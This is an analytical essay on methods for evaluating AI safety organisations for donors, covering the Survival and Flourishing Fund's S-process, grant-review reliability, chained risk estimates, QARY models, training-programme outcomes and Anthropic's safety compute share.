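Sempere estimates that the procedure took 20 to 40 person-hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 per grant, and that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate all the grants connected with effective altruism in a year. He recommends it for quick evaluations and for finding out where people disagree. For important decisions he would rather estimate each step from research to reduced risk, as he did very roughly for GovAI.

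### From opinions to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on his donations, asks its experts to estimate the value of the next dollar, which is closer to what a donor needs to know. In its S-process (short for "simulation process"), each expert, or recommender, draws a curve for every applicant that shows how valuable another dollar would be, given how much the applicant already has. The curve falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless. The recommenders discuss their curves and revise them. A program then allocates the money in small amounts, with each recommender in turn giving to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, until the money runs out.

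Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, have $400,000 each, and the program moves $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each recommender values the first $100,000 given to each of three invented groups. Each value falls by one point for every $100,000 the group has already received from anyone.

| | Ruth's value | Omar's value |
|---|---|---|
| Group G | 10 | 0 |
| Group H | 6 | 8 |
| Group J | 0 | 6.5 |

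Ruth goes first and gives to G, which she still values at 9 afterwards. Omar gives to H, which drops to 7 for him. Both repeat their choices on their second turns, and Omar then values H at 6. He gives to J on his third turn, which lowers its value to 5.5, so he returns to H on his fourth. Ruth chooses G every time. In the end G, which Omar considers worthless, has the most money at $400,000, while H has $300,000 and J has $100,000.

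The program could instead average the two recommenders' curves and spend all $800,000 on whatever had the highest average. G and H would then get $400,000 each, and J would get nothing. The two rules differ more if Omar thinks G is harmful and scores every $100,000 it receives at −4. Averaging would then give $100,000 to G, $500,000 to H and $200,000 to J. Under the turn-taking rule, G would still get $400,000, because Omar's low opinion affects only his own turns.

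Turn-taking lets one enthusiast get an unusual project funded without persuading a committee, which is useful in a field where nobody knows which approach will work. But the resulting grants are a poor record of what the experts believe as a group.

The rule also gives recommenders a reason to hold back, because if Ruth and Omar both like H, each would prefer the other to pay for it. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, July 2026) describes a new platform that uses a version of the S-process for any donor giving at least $100,000 a year. On the platform, people who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so they gain less by waiting.

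### What one round's grants show about disagreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the results of a round in which twelve recommenders allocated $34.3 million. Six recommenders worked on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The fund also added an artificial recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone's. These are the results for five of the organisations, in thousands of dollars:

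| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |

The Freedom Track gave MIRI 34 times as much as the Main Track did, but this gap may overstate how much the recommenders disagreed. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and the fund has not let recommenders give money to groups in which they have a conflict of interest. The other Main Track recommenders could see that MIRI was already getting a lot from elsewhere, which lowers the value each would put on giving it another dollar. Most of MIRI's money was a promise to match other people's donations, and the fund's program favoured applicants who accepted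 matching.

The tracks also had different aims. Shapira (2026) explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn's first priority is the risk of extinction from AI, while the Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of power and the Fairness Track is about using AI to help people who have little. Two recommenders could therefore agree about what a group achieves and still give it different amounts. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that recommenders often ignored the boundaries between tracks, so the different aims explain less of the variation in amounts than they otherwise might.

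The results for FAR AI and GovAI suggest a different pattern. The three tracks together gave FAR AI $243,000, while the average recommender alone gave it $676,000. This would be expected if many recommenders thought well of the group but few made it their first choice, as with Group H in the example. A donor who looked only at the recommenders' own choices would underestimate how widely people approve of FAR AI.

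The curves would be much better evidence of disagreement than the grants, but the announcement gives only the grant amounts. Even the curves might understate the disagreement. A recommender in the 2021 round recalled that nobody had entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, although he thought honest values should. Similar experts using Sempere's app produced scales that covered at least five orders of magnitude. Either the fund's applicants are much more alike than a forum comment and Shannon's paper, which is likely, or people narrow the range of their numbers when real money depends on them.

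Recommenders also have very little time. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after a first filter, and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, including meetings. That is about nine minutes per application. He spent more, sometimes several times more, and still couldn't keep track of them all. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had to rely substantially on rules of thumb in the two previous rounds. When recommenders have this little time, their agreement about a group may reflect its reputation.

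### How reliable is grant review in other sciences?

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) compared the ratings and written comments that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications for medical research grants. It found that two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than two ratings of different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers who saw the same faults could give different scores.

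All 25 applications eventually won funding, some after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that studying only strong applications can greatly reduce reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Suppose the true quality of all applications has a standard deviation of 2 points, and each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1.5. Reliability is then 4 ÷ (4 + 2.25) = 0.64. For only the best applications, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1, although the reviewers are just as careful. In real data from two funders, Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 for the full range of applications, and estimates that were often zero for the best ones.

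Reviewers can therefore be good at rejecting weak applications but nearly useless at ranking strong ones. The low figure is probably the relevant one for a donor choosing between five well-regarded safety groups. This pattern also helps to explain why Sempere's researchers could agree on the order of 15 very different works.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters whether their scores predict results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications, after controlling for the applicant's past publications, grants, institution and career stage. The reviewers therefore seem to have seen something in the proposals beyond the applicant's reputation.

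Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that reviewers had placed in roughly the top fifth, and found that the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. They argued that this is the range that matters because the NIH now rejects most applications outside it.

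Both findings can be true. Suppose that a typical grant's citations differ from the median by a factor of 2.7, and that a grant scored one standard deviation lower than another can expect 15 percent fewer citations. The higher-scored of the two will then get more citations only about 55 percent of the time. A funder who follows the scores over thousands of grants will do noticeably better than one who picks at random, but a donor who follows them once will hardly notice a benefit.

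Li and Agha tested the reviewers only against citations and similar counts, which are a doubtful guide to the value of research. Nobody has tested opinions about safety groups even against those. A fund could at least repeat the four-panel experiment on a smaller scale, by giving two panels the same safety groups and the same instructions, with no contact between them. If the second panel took as long as Sempere's, it would add 20 to 40 hours for nine grants. If the panels disagreed, the donor would learn before spending the money that at least one of them was wrong.

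## Can a group's effect on risk be built up from a chain of estimates?

An evaluator can put a probability or a size on each step from a group's work to lower risk, then multiply them. Sempere preferred this method for important decisions. Anyone who dislikes the answer can look for the step they disagree with, whereas a panel can agree about a group without recording why.

### The GovAI estimate

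In 2022 Sempere tried to work out GovAI's effect on risk from a chain of estimates. GovAI was a convenient subject because it had published how it hoped to have an effect, partly by getting people into positions where they could carry out safety strategies. Sempere's chain follows one route, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

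| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12 percent |
| If so, someone builds it in Britain | 30 percent |
| If so, the builder is DeepMind | 90 percent |
| GovAI's effect on the chance that it goes well | from 50 to 55 percent |

The first three steps give a 3.24 percent chance that the scenario happens. If GovAI then raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points, it lowers existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 0.0324 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

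Sempere's post gives 8.1 basis points, exactly half as much. The only way to get this from his numbers is to also multiply by the 50 percent baseline. That would be correct if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 52.5 percent, a relative increase of 5 percent, but he wrote 55 percent.

He then replaced the single numbers with ranges of 1 to 30 percent for the date, 10 to 50 percent for Britain, 80 to 100 percent for DeepMind, and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. He reports a result of 52 basis points, though later in the same post he gives the figure as 72. He defines a range as a skewed distribution with 90 percent of its probability between the two ends, cut off at 100 percent. Under that definition, the four averages are about 9, 25, 89 and 2.6 percent. Their product is about 5 basis points, so the 52 looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point.

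The average of 5 basis points overstates the typical value because a few very high values pull it up. The median is about 1 basis point, and the middle 90 percent of values run from less than 0.1 to about 20.

The size of GovAI's effect accounts for around 60 percent of this uncertainty, measured by the variance of the logarithm, and the date of AGI accounts for most of the rest. Sempere called the effect the key number. He chose five points mostly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this way of estimating it very crude, and could imagine a better estimate being below half a point. Dafoe's job is some evidence that GovAI has influence, but nobody has data on how much a person in that job changes the outcome, or on what another candidate would have done.

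Cutting a risk from 50 percent to 45 percent takes about 0.15 of Gan's log-hazard units. Gan assumes that safety learning at a lab in normal operation achieves that in less than two months. This rough comparison makes a five-point reduction seem less implausible, though Gan fitted the rate of learning to a guess too.

The chain also leaves out every other way GovAI could reduce risk. Suppose its published work adds one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome when anyone other than DeepMind's British operation builds AGI before 2030. That adds 0.12 × 0.73 × 0.01, or nearly 9 basis points, more than half of the original 16. Multiplying estimates discounts one plan for the ways it can fail, so an evaluator has to add up several chains when a group could succeed in different ways.

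The method has a more basic weakness when it is used to rank similar groups. If a second institute also hopes to influence DeepMind, the first three steps cancel out, and the ranking depends only on how many points the evaluator credits to each institute, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. A donor choosing between GovAI and a group that drafts American legislation would learn more, because the donor would have to estimate how likely AGI is to come from Britain.

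### Stopping at research years

An evaluator can avoid guessing at the final effect on risk by stopping at an earlier step. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models of programmes that draw people into safety research. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for machine learning. The scientist works on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other people's work counts for more or less than this, according to a set of weights:

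QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over the 60 years after the programme starts.

| Term | Meaning | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| s | Type of researcher | 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student |
| a | Ability, relative to the average machine learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 10 in two benchmark cases |
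| L(t) | Time spent on research | 1 for a full year |
| r(t) | Relevance of the topic | 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for trojans |
| p(t) | Productivity, relative to the researcher's peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| d(t) | Value of research at that date, relative to now | Falls by 20 percent a year |
| q(t) | Chance of still working in AI | Falls over a career |

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it.

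The simplest example in the models is a student who will graduate in two years and has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist. With the programme, the student would work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant to safety, which counts as zero. If every other weight is 1, the programme adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. For ten such students at a total cost of $200,000, it produces 58 QARYs per million dollars.

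If research loses 20 percent of its value for every year it is delayed, the 58 years are worth only 2.87 present years (0.8² ÷ ln 1.25), and the same student is worth 0.057 QARYs. The estimate for the programme falls from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9. A discount rate of 10 percent would give 7.7, and 30 percent would give 1.4.

These are the results for the real programmes, along with two benchmarks in which a donor simply pays someone very able to study trojans:

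| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Benchmark: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Benchmark: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
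| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the models, holding a social event is about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring an excellent scientist. A reader who went through the code was surprised to find that this required each of roughly 300 guests to gain about half a QARY. The modellers had asked people who run such programmes what they thought guests worked on before and after the event. They acknowledged that this was a poor method for such an important number, and suggested that future assessments compare participants' research records with those of a control group. They also calculated that a programme's benefit could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics are relevant.

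The discount rate affects the ranking as well as the totals. Before the modellers allowed for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving the field, the stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per million dollars and the trojan prize 5,500. With those adjustments, the stipends scored 340 and the prize 390, mainly because undergraduates do most of their research much later than the professionals who enter prizes. Among the four student programmes, the student group, which includes PhD students, comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

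The modellers discounted research by 20 percent a year because new research topics often grow exponentially, so a person who starts early can influence many who follow. Others think the best safety work will require studying more advanced AI models. Someone who believes research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year would count a research year eight years from now as 4.3 present years, while the modellers' discount makes it worth 0.17.

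The assumption about ability matters just as much. The benchmark scientist is credited with 84 QARYs in one year because the modellers assumed an ability of 10 and a relevance of 10, then subtracted a little for delay and productivity. With average ability, the scientist would score 17 QARYs per million dollars instead of 170, and would drop from just above the student group to just below the summer course.

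This is why QARYs are a poor tool for ranking safety groups. They count labour, weighted by how good the evaluator thinks it is, and no term in the formula depends on what anyone discovers. Suppose Groups K and L each employ ten scientists on the same topic for $3 million a year. If an evaluator enters an ability of 2 for K and 1 for L, K will come out twice as productive, but only because the evaluator assumed it. The modellers suggest that measures of research output, such as highly cited papers, might suit research labs better. QARYs make more sense for training programmes, since an evaluator can at least check how many participants become researchers.

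### Counting new researchers

The organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned such a check from Arb Research, a small consultancy. The camp puts newcomers into teams that spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor. Arb's directors had attended the camp. They left the investigation to a colleague, but both they and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

Arb started from a simple formula for a whole field:

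field productivity = researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Allocation means how well the field matches people to projects. Arb argued that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and that a few weeks at a camp probably wouldn't change the other three factors for long. Arb therefore counted new researchers and did not try to judge the quality of their work.

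Arb tracked 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded those with earlier experience in related research, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. But people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, and if the camp changed nobody else's career, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb estimated the rate at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

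A camp of 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on how the organisers run it. Each new researcher therefore costs between $6,000 (the cheap camp, if 10 percent of participants become researchers) and $60,000 (the expensive one, if 5 percent do). Arb's headline range was $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 a year.

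Eight successes out of 101 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent. A bigger problem is that Arb had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have become safety researchers anyway. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests comparing people just above a programme's admission bar with people just below it. That might be hard for the camp, which one alumnus recalls accepting about 80 percent of applicants in 2018.

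Several programmes may also count the same person as a success. One reader wrote that he got his start in alignment through the camp, then took an introductory course and attended MATS, a more selective training programme. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the funder's surveys found large effects from past programmes of this kind. If those surveys asked people what had influenced them, they would share some of these problems.

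One of the report's authors later converted its results into QARYs. If a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars. A reader objected that the Center for AI Safety counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and that at a 20 percent discount rate an endless career is worth about five years of work done now. The author then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing, which gives 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 = 75 QARYs per million dollars. A three-year delay before they start would halve that figure.

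The camp's score of 75 falls between those of the summer course and the student group. It is calculated as if every new scientist had average ability and worked on a topic no more relevant than adversarial robustness. If their topics were ten times as relevant, the score would be 750, higher than those of the undergraduate stipends and the trojan prize. Arb's data help show how many researchers the camp produces, but not which of these weights is right.

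### Basis points per dollar

The published figures from 2026 that come closest to the estimates Trazzi wanted are for the field as a whole. Sempere's post, published in 2026 but written some years earlier, divides the field's total cost by its total effect. He assumes that the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 members, that they cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years on average, and that together they have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.

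Employing 1,000 people for five years at $100,000 a year each costs $500 million. If they lowered risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points, each basis point cost $5 million. If they lowered it by only one basis point, that basis point cost $500 million. Sempere's full calculation gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Expressed as risk reduction per million dollars, the median is 0.037 basis points. He started from the whole field because one researcher's effect is too small to have intuitions about. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the field had reduced risk by more than he assumed and that it might have fewer people, each costing more.

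Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a chain of estimates to work out the effect of a single career. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing between safety research and business, assumed that each doubling of the total safety research ever done cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percent. The figure came from a commenter's suggestion of 5 to 10 percent, and Hazem was least confident about this input. Hazem estimated that a new graduate with 3.6 years before AGI arrives would add about 1.7 quality-adjusted years to the field's 15,000, and that 30 percent of that work would not have happened otherwise.

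Hazem expressed the result in equivalent donations to global health charities, but the same inputs also give a result in basis points. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling, which lowers risk by about 8 parts in a million. Applying 30 percent of that reduction to a 25 percent risk of catastrophe gives about 0.006 basis points for the career. If the career costs $100,000 a year, that is nearly 0.02 basis points per million dollars, about half of Sempere's median. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because both depend on an invented number for the effect of the whole field.

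*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses different invented numbers and gets much larger effects. It assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, with each extra person lowering it by less than the one before. Under that assumption, one more career would have removed 0.49 basis points of risk when the field had about 350 people, and would remove about 0.16 at the 2025 estimate of roughly 1,100 people. If risk instead fell in a straight line by ten percentage points as the field grew from 350 to 10,000 people, each career would remove 0.1 basis points. All three figures are at least 16 times the one from Hazem's inputs.

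None of these models can rank groups, since they spread the field's effect over everyone in it. One version of the microdoom model assumes that a tenth of the people do 90 percent of the good. If 350 people together remove ten percentage points of risk, the average person removes 2.9 basis points and the median person 0.3. A donor would still have to find out which groups employ the top tenth.

### Errors and harms

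Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the uncertainty grow. If a chain has five factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If an optimistic evaluator overestimates every factor by 3 times, the product will be too high by a factor of 243.

Simpler mistakes have been just as damaging. The GovAI estimate with ranges appears to be ten times too high. Hazem's original article used a 0.75 percent risk of catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose published estimate was 25 percent, 33 times as high. Sempere's 2026 post quotes default figures from a Rethink Priorities model, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6 percentage points, and converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Dividing the cost by 60 basis points gives $133 million to $333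 million per basis point, about 83 times as much. Errors this large are hard to notice because nobody has a good enough idea of the right answer.

Publishing the numbers does help, because readers can spot errors. A member of Samotsvety read Hazem's article and pointed out that the figure was wrong. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, then warned readers that other inputs were probably wrong too. A grantmaker who had the same figure in mind while deciding on a grant would probably never have found out that it was wrong.

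These chains all also assume that safety work helps. Dickens told Hazem that the biggest omission was the possibility of net harm. He thinks much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, replied that even useless work does harm by taking attention away from better work.

An evaluator can add this possibility to a chain. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that doubling safety research cuts risk by 5 percent and a 40 percent chance that it raises risk by 5 percent. The expected cut is then 1 percent, a fifth of what Hazem assumed. If the chance of harm is above 50 percent, the doubling is expected to raise risk. Dickens would rather that people starting a career in safety could explain why earlier work did harm and how they would avoid doing the same. He thought this was a better response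 than adjusting the inputs.

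## Does a group's choice of inputs reveal how productive it is?

A chain of estimates always contains a guess about how much the research achieves. Economists who study factories often avoid such guesses by looking at what producers buy. A baker who gets more bread from each oven has a reason to install more ovens, so an outsider can infer from the purchase something the baker knows about the business. Safety groups also decide how many people to hire and how much compute to use, and they presumably understand their own work better than a donor does.

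### How economists use inputs

Economists usually start from a production function, and the most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = αK^γ L^(1−γ)

For a safety group, Y is output, K is compute and L is the number of researchers. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, measures how compute-intensive the work is. With 1 percent more compute, output rises by about γ percent. The multiplier α is productivity, so a group with twice the α gets twice the output from the same researchers and compute.

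The simplest way to estimate γ is from factor shares, the share of spending that goes to each input. If a group can buy as much as it likes at fixed prices and wastes nothing, compute's share of its spending equals γ. Suppose a group spends $1 million on 50 units of compute and $2 million on 10 researchers. Then γ is 1/3, and the inputs combine to 50^(1/3) × 10^(2/3) = 17.1. If we knew that the group's output was 34.2 units, we could calculate that α is 34.2 / 17.1 = 2. We can therefore estimate γ from spending records alone, but to calculate α we also need the output, which nobody can observe for a safety group.

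Control functions address the problem that managers know roughly how productive their firm is, and those with productive firms buy more inputs. An economist who simply compares output with inputs will therefore attribute some of the effect of productivity to the inputs. In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes published a solution in a study of American makers of telecommunications equipment. They assumed that, among firms of the same age with the same capital, the more productive ones invest more. A firm's investment, age and capital together then indicate how productive it is, and the economist can hold this indicator constant while estimating the effect of labour. They then estimated the effect of capital by assuming that firms chose their capital before they learned the latest change in their productivity. They also corrected for unproductive firms that closed and left the data. The output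 that the inputs don't explain is the estimate of productivity, apart from random error.

This method needs output data too, usually sales adjusted for inflation. It also works only if investment depends on productivity and not on luck. If two equally productive safety groups apply for a large grant and only one gets it, the winner will invest more, and anyone using the method would wrongly conclude that it is more productive.

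Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, explain why neither method works well for academic research. Knowledge is hard to count, universities and funders often allocate research inputs without using prices, and researchers struggle to change their inputs quickly. An economist therefore can't infer a researcher's productivity from the inputs they observe. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham instead ask researchers what they would give up for more of an input.

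### Productivity drops out of the mix

Suppose safety groups did buy everything at market prices. A researcher costs w a year and a unit of compute costs r. A group gets the most output for its money when the last dollar spent on compute adds as much output as the last dollar spent on researchers. Otherwise, it could produce more by moving a dollar from one to the other.

In the Cobb-Douglas function, one more unit of compute adds γY/K to output, so a dollar of compute adds γY/(rK). One more researcher adds (1−γ)Y/L, so a dollar of researcher time adds (1−γ)Y/(wL). Setting these equal gives

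γY/(rK) = (1−γ)Y/(wL)

Y is on both sides, so it cancels and takes α with it. Rearranging what is left gives the cheapest mix:

K/L = [γ/(1−γ)] × (w/r)

For example, suppose γ is 1/3, a researcher costs $200,000 a year and a unit of compute costs $20,000. Then w/r is 10, and the best mix is 5 units of compute per researcher. Groups M and N both face these prices and have $3 million a year to spend, so each employs 10 researchers and uses 50 units of compute. M, with an α of 1, produces 17.1 units of output and N, with an α of 3, produces 51.3, but their payrolls and computing bills are identical.

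A group's mix of inputs doesn't reveal its productivity, because higher productivity makes both inputs more useful in the same proportion. If N's leaders are better at choosing research questions, an hour of a researcher's time and an hour on a chip both achieve more, so N has no reason to swap one for the other. An evaluator who knows the input prices can learn from the mix that a group is compute-intensive, perhaps because it trains models instead of proving theorems, but not whether that training is useful.

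### Losing the prices as well

Without knowing input prices, an evaluator can't even tell how compute-intensive the work is. The table shows the values of γ that would make 5 units of compute per researcher the cheapest mix.

| Cost of a researcher ÷ cost of a unit of compute | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.83 |

This is a practical difficulty for safety groups, because people often accept lower pay to work for a cause they believe in. Suppose a group pays its 10 researchers $100,000 each, when other employers would pay them $200,000. At the market wage, w/r is 10 and γ is 1/3, but at the group's wage, w/r is 5 and γ is 1/2. The group's wage seems the right one to use, since the group based its decisions on it. But the payroll doesn't show what the group would have had to pay to expand. If only ten suitable people will work for $100,000, an eleventh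 might cost $200,000.

An error in γ could change a ranking even if output were observable. Suppose Groups T and U produce the same output and have the same γ. T uses 50 units of compute and 10 researchers, while U uses 10 units of compute and 20 researchers. Their mix of inputs might differ because a cloud provider gives T free credits. To find which group is more productive, an evaluator has to combine compute and researchers into a single measure of inputs, which requires a value for γ.

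| Assumed γ | T's combined inputs | U's combined inputs | More productive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 17.4 | T, by 26 percent |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 15.9 | U, by 8 percent |
| 0.50 | 22.4 | 14.1 | U, by 58 percent |

U employs twice as many people as T but uses a fifth of the compute, so U looks wasteful if compute matters little, and T looks wasteful if it matters a lot.

### Does size reveal productivity?

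The amount of inputs a group uses might depend on its productivity, even if the mix doesn't. A productive group has more reason to grow, and many donors probably assume that a large group is productive.

To see what size can reveal, combine compute and researchers into a single input X, and let output be αX. Each unit of output is worth p to whoever decides on the group's size. Costs have to rise faster than size, or a worthwhile group would grow without limit. Let the cost be kX², where a higher k means that growth becomes expensive sooner, for instance because good managers are hard to find. The decision-maker chooses X to maximise pαX − kX². The last unit of input is worth pα and costs 2kX, so the best size is

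X = pα/(2k)

Size does depend on α, but it depends just as much on p and k. These three invented groups all choose a size of 10:

| | Output value (p) | Productivity (α) | Cost (k) | Size (X) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive group | 1 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Cheaply supplied group | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Group convinced of its importance | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Bertolotti and colleagues make the same point with a cost of X^c, where the exponent c differs between producers. A producer with c = 2 and pα = 20 would choose a size of 10, and so would one with c = 3 and pα = 300. Anyone who sees only the size could be wrong about productivity by a factor of 15.

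Knowing a group's costs would help, but its choice of inputs would still reveal only p multiplied by α. In a market, p is the output price, which is public, so an economist can divide by it to find α. For safety research, p depends on beliefs about the danger, because the same work removes more percentage points from a 75 percent risk than from a 5 percent one. Suppose two groups value each percentage point equally and have the same productivity and costs. If one group's leaders believe the risk is 75 percent and the other's believe it is 5 percent, the first group would choose to be more than seven times as large as the second.

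A nonprofit that spends whatever it raises doesn't choose its size, so p and α affect its inputs only through its funders' opinions.

### Who chooses the inputs?

For many safety groups, someone outside the group decides how many resources it gets. Inside an AI company, managers divide the compute between the safety team and everyone else. The safety team can ask for more, but it usually can't buy more with money saved elsewhere. Its compute depends on what the managers believe about its work and how much they want the same chips for a new product.

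Managers also make some of these decisions long before anyone uses the chips. Gan cites a statement by Anthropic that it obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it needs the capacity. The amount of compute a team uses today could therefore reflect what managers expected two years ago.

Donated computing credits also make a group's inputs a poor guide to its productivity. Suppose a cloud provider gives a nonprofit $1 million of credits that expire in December and that it can't resell. The nonprofit will use them all, even on experiments it would never have paid for, because unused credits are worth nothing to it. Its compute then depends on how much the provider donated, not on γ or α.

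Grants often come with conditions. If a funder supplies a group's whole budget and specifies how much to spend on compute, the funder chooses both K and L. The formula for size still applies, but α is the funder's estimate of productivity and p is the value the funder puts on lower risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute very different amounts in 2025, although its productivity was the same.

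A funder's beliefs can still be useful evidence, especially if the funder has seen unpublished work. But a donor who treats a group's size as a sign of productivity is relying on the judgment of earlier funders, who may have relied on each other. Three large grants to the same group could come from three independent assessments, or from one assessment that two other funders trusted.

Access to unreleased models is even harder to include, because it has neither a price nor an obvious unit. Suppose access doubles what any team can achieve with the same people and compute. An evaluator who leaves it out of the production function will conclude that a company's safety team has twice the α of an outside group, even if its researchers are no better. Bertolotti and colleagues warn that unmeasured inputs inflate estimates of productivity. The outside group might also hire more theorists because they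 don't need the access. An evaluator would then mistake its response to the restriction for a preference for theory.

### How much compute does safety research get?

The best public figure for a company's safety inputs is still Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The document also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic says outside evaluators will get access to its internal data and monitor such figures.

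The estimate relies on best-effort labels from a single week, July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One large experiment starting or finishing that week could have changed the result.

Labeling also requires deciding how to count work that serves both safety and capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally, and therefore called its safety figure conservative. If a tenth of all research compute was of this kind, crediting half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 11. The true amount of mixed work could well be larger.

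The two news reports disagree about another figure from the same disclosure. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12 percent in research carried out by AI. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all the company's research compute, which would not measure safety's share at all. If Soni is correct, the company could change its overall safety share just by giving more of its research to AI agents.

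The estimate can be converted into a rough dollar amount. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, at most 27 percent of compute spending served paying customers. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took between half and three quarters of the total, 6 percent of research spending would be about $170 million to $250 million a quarter, or $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year.

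Even this doesn't allow a reliable estimate of γ, because nobody outside the company knows how many safety researchers it has. If each one costs $1 million a year, compute makes up about 95 percent of the spending on safety research with 40 researchers, which was one disputed estimate in 2025, and about two thirds with 400.

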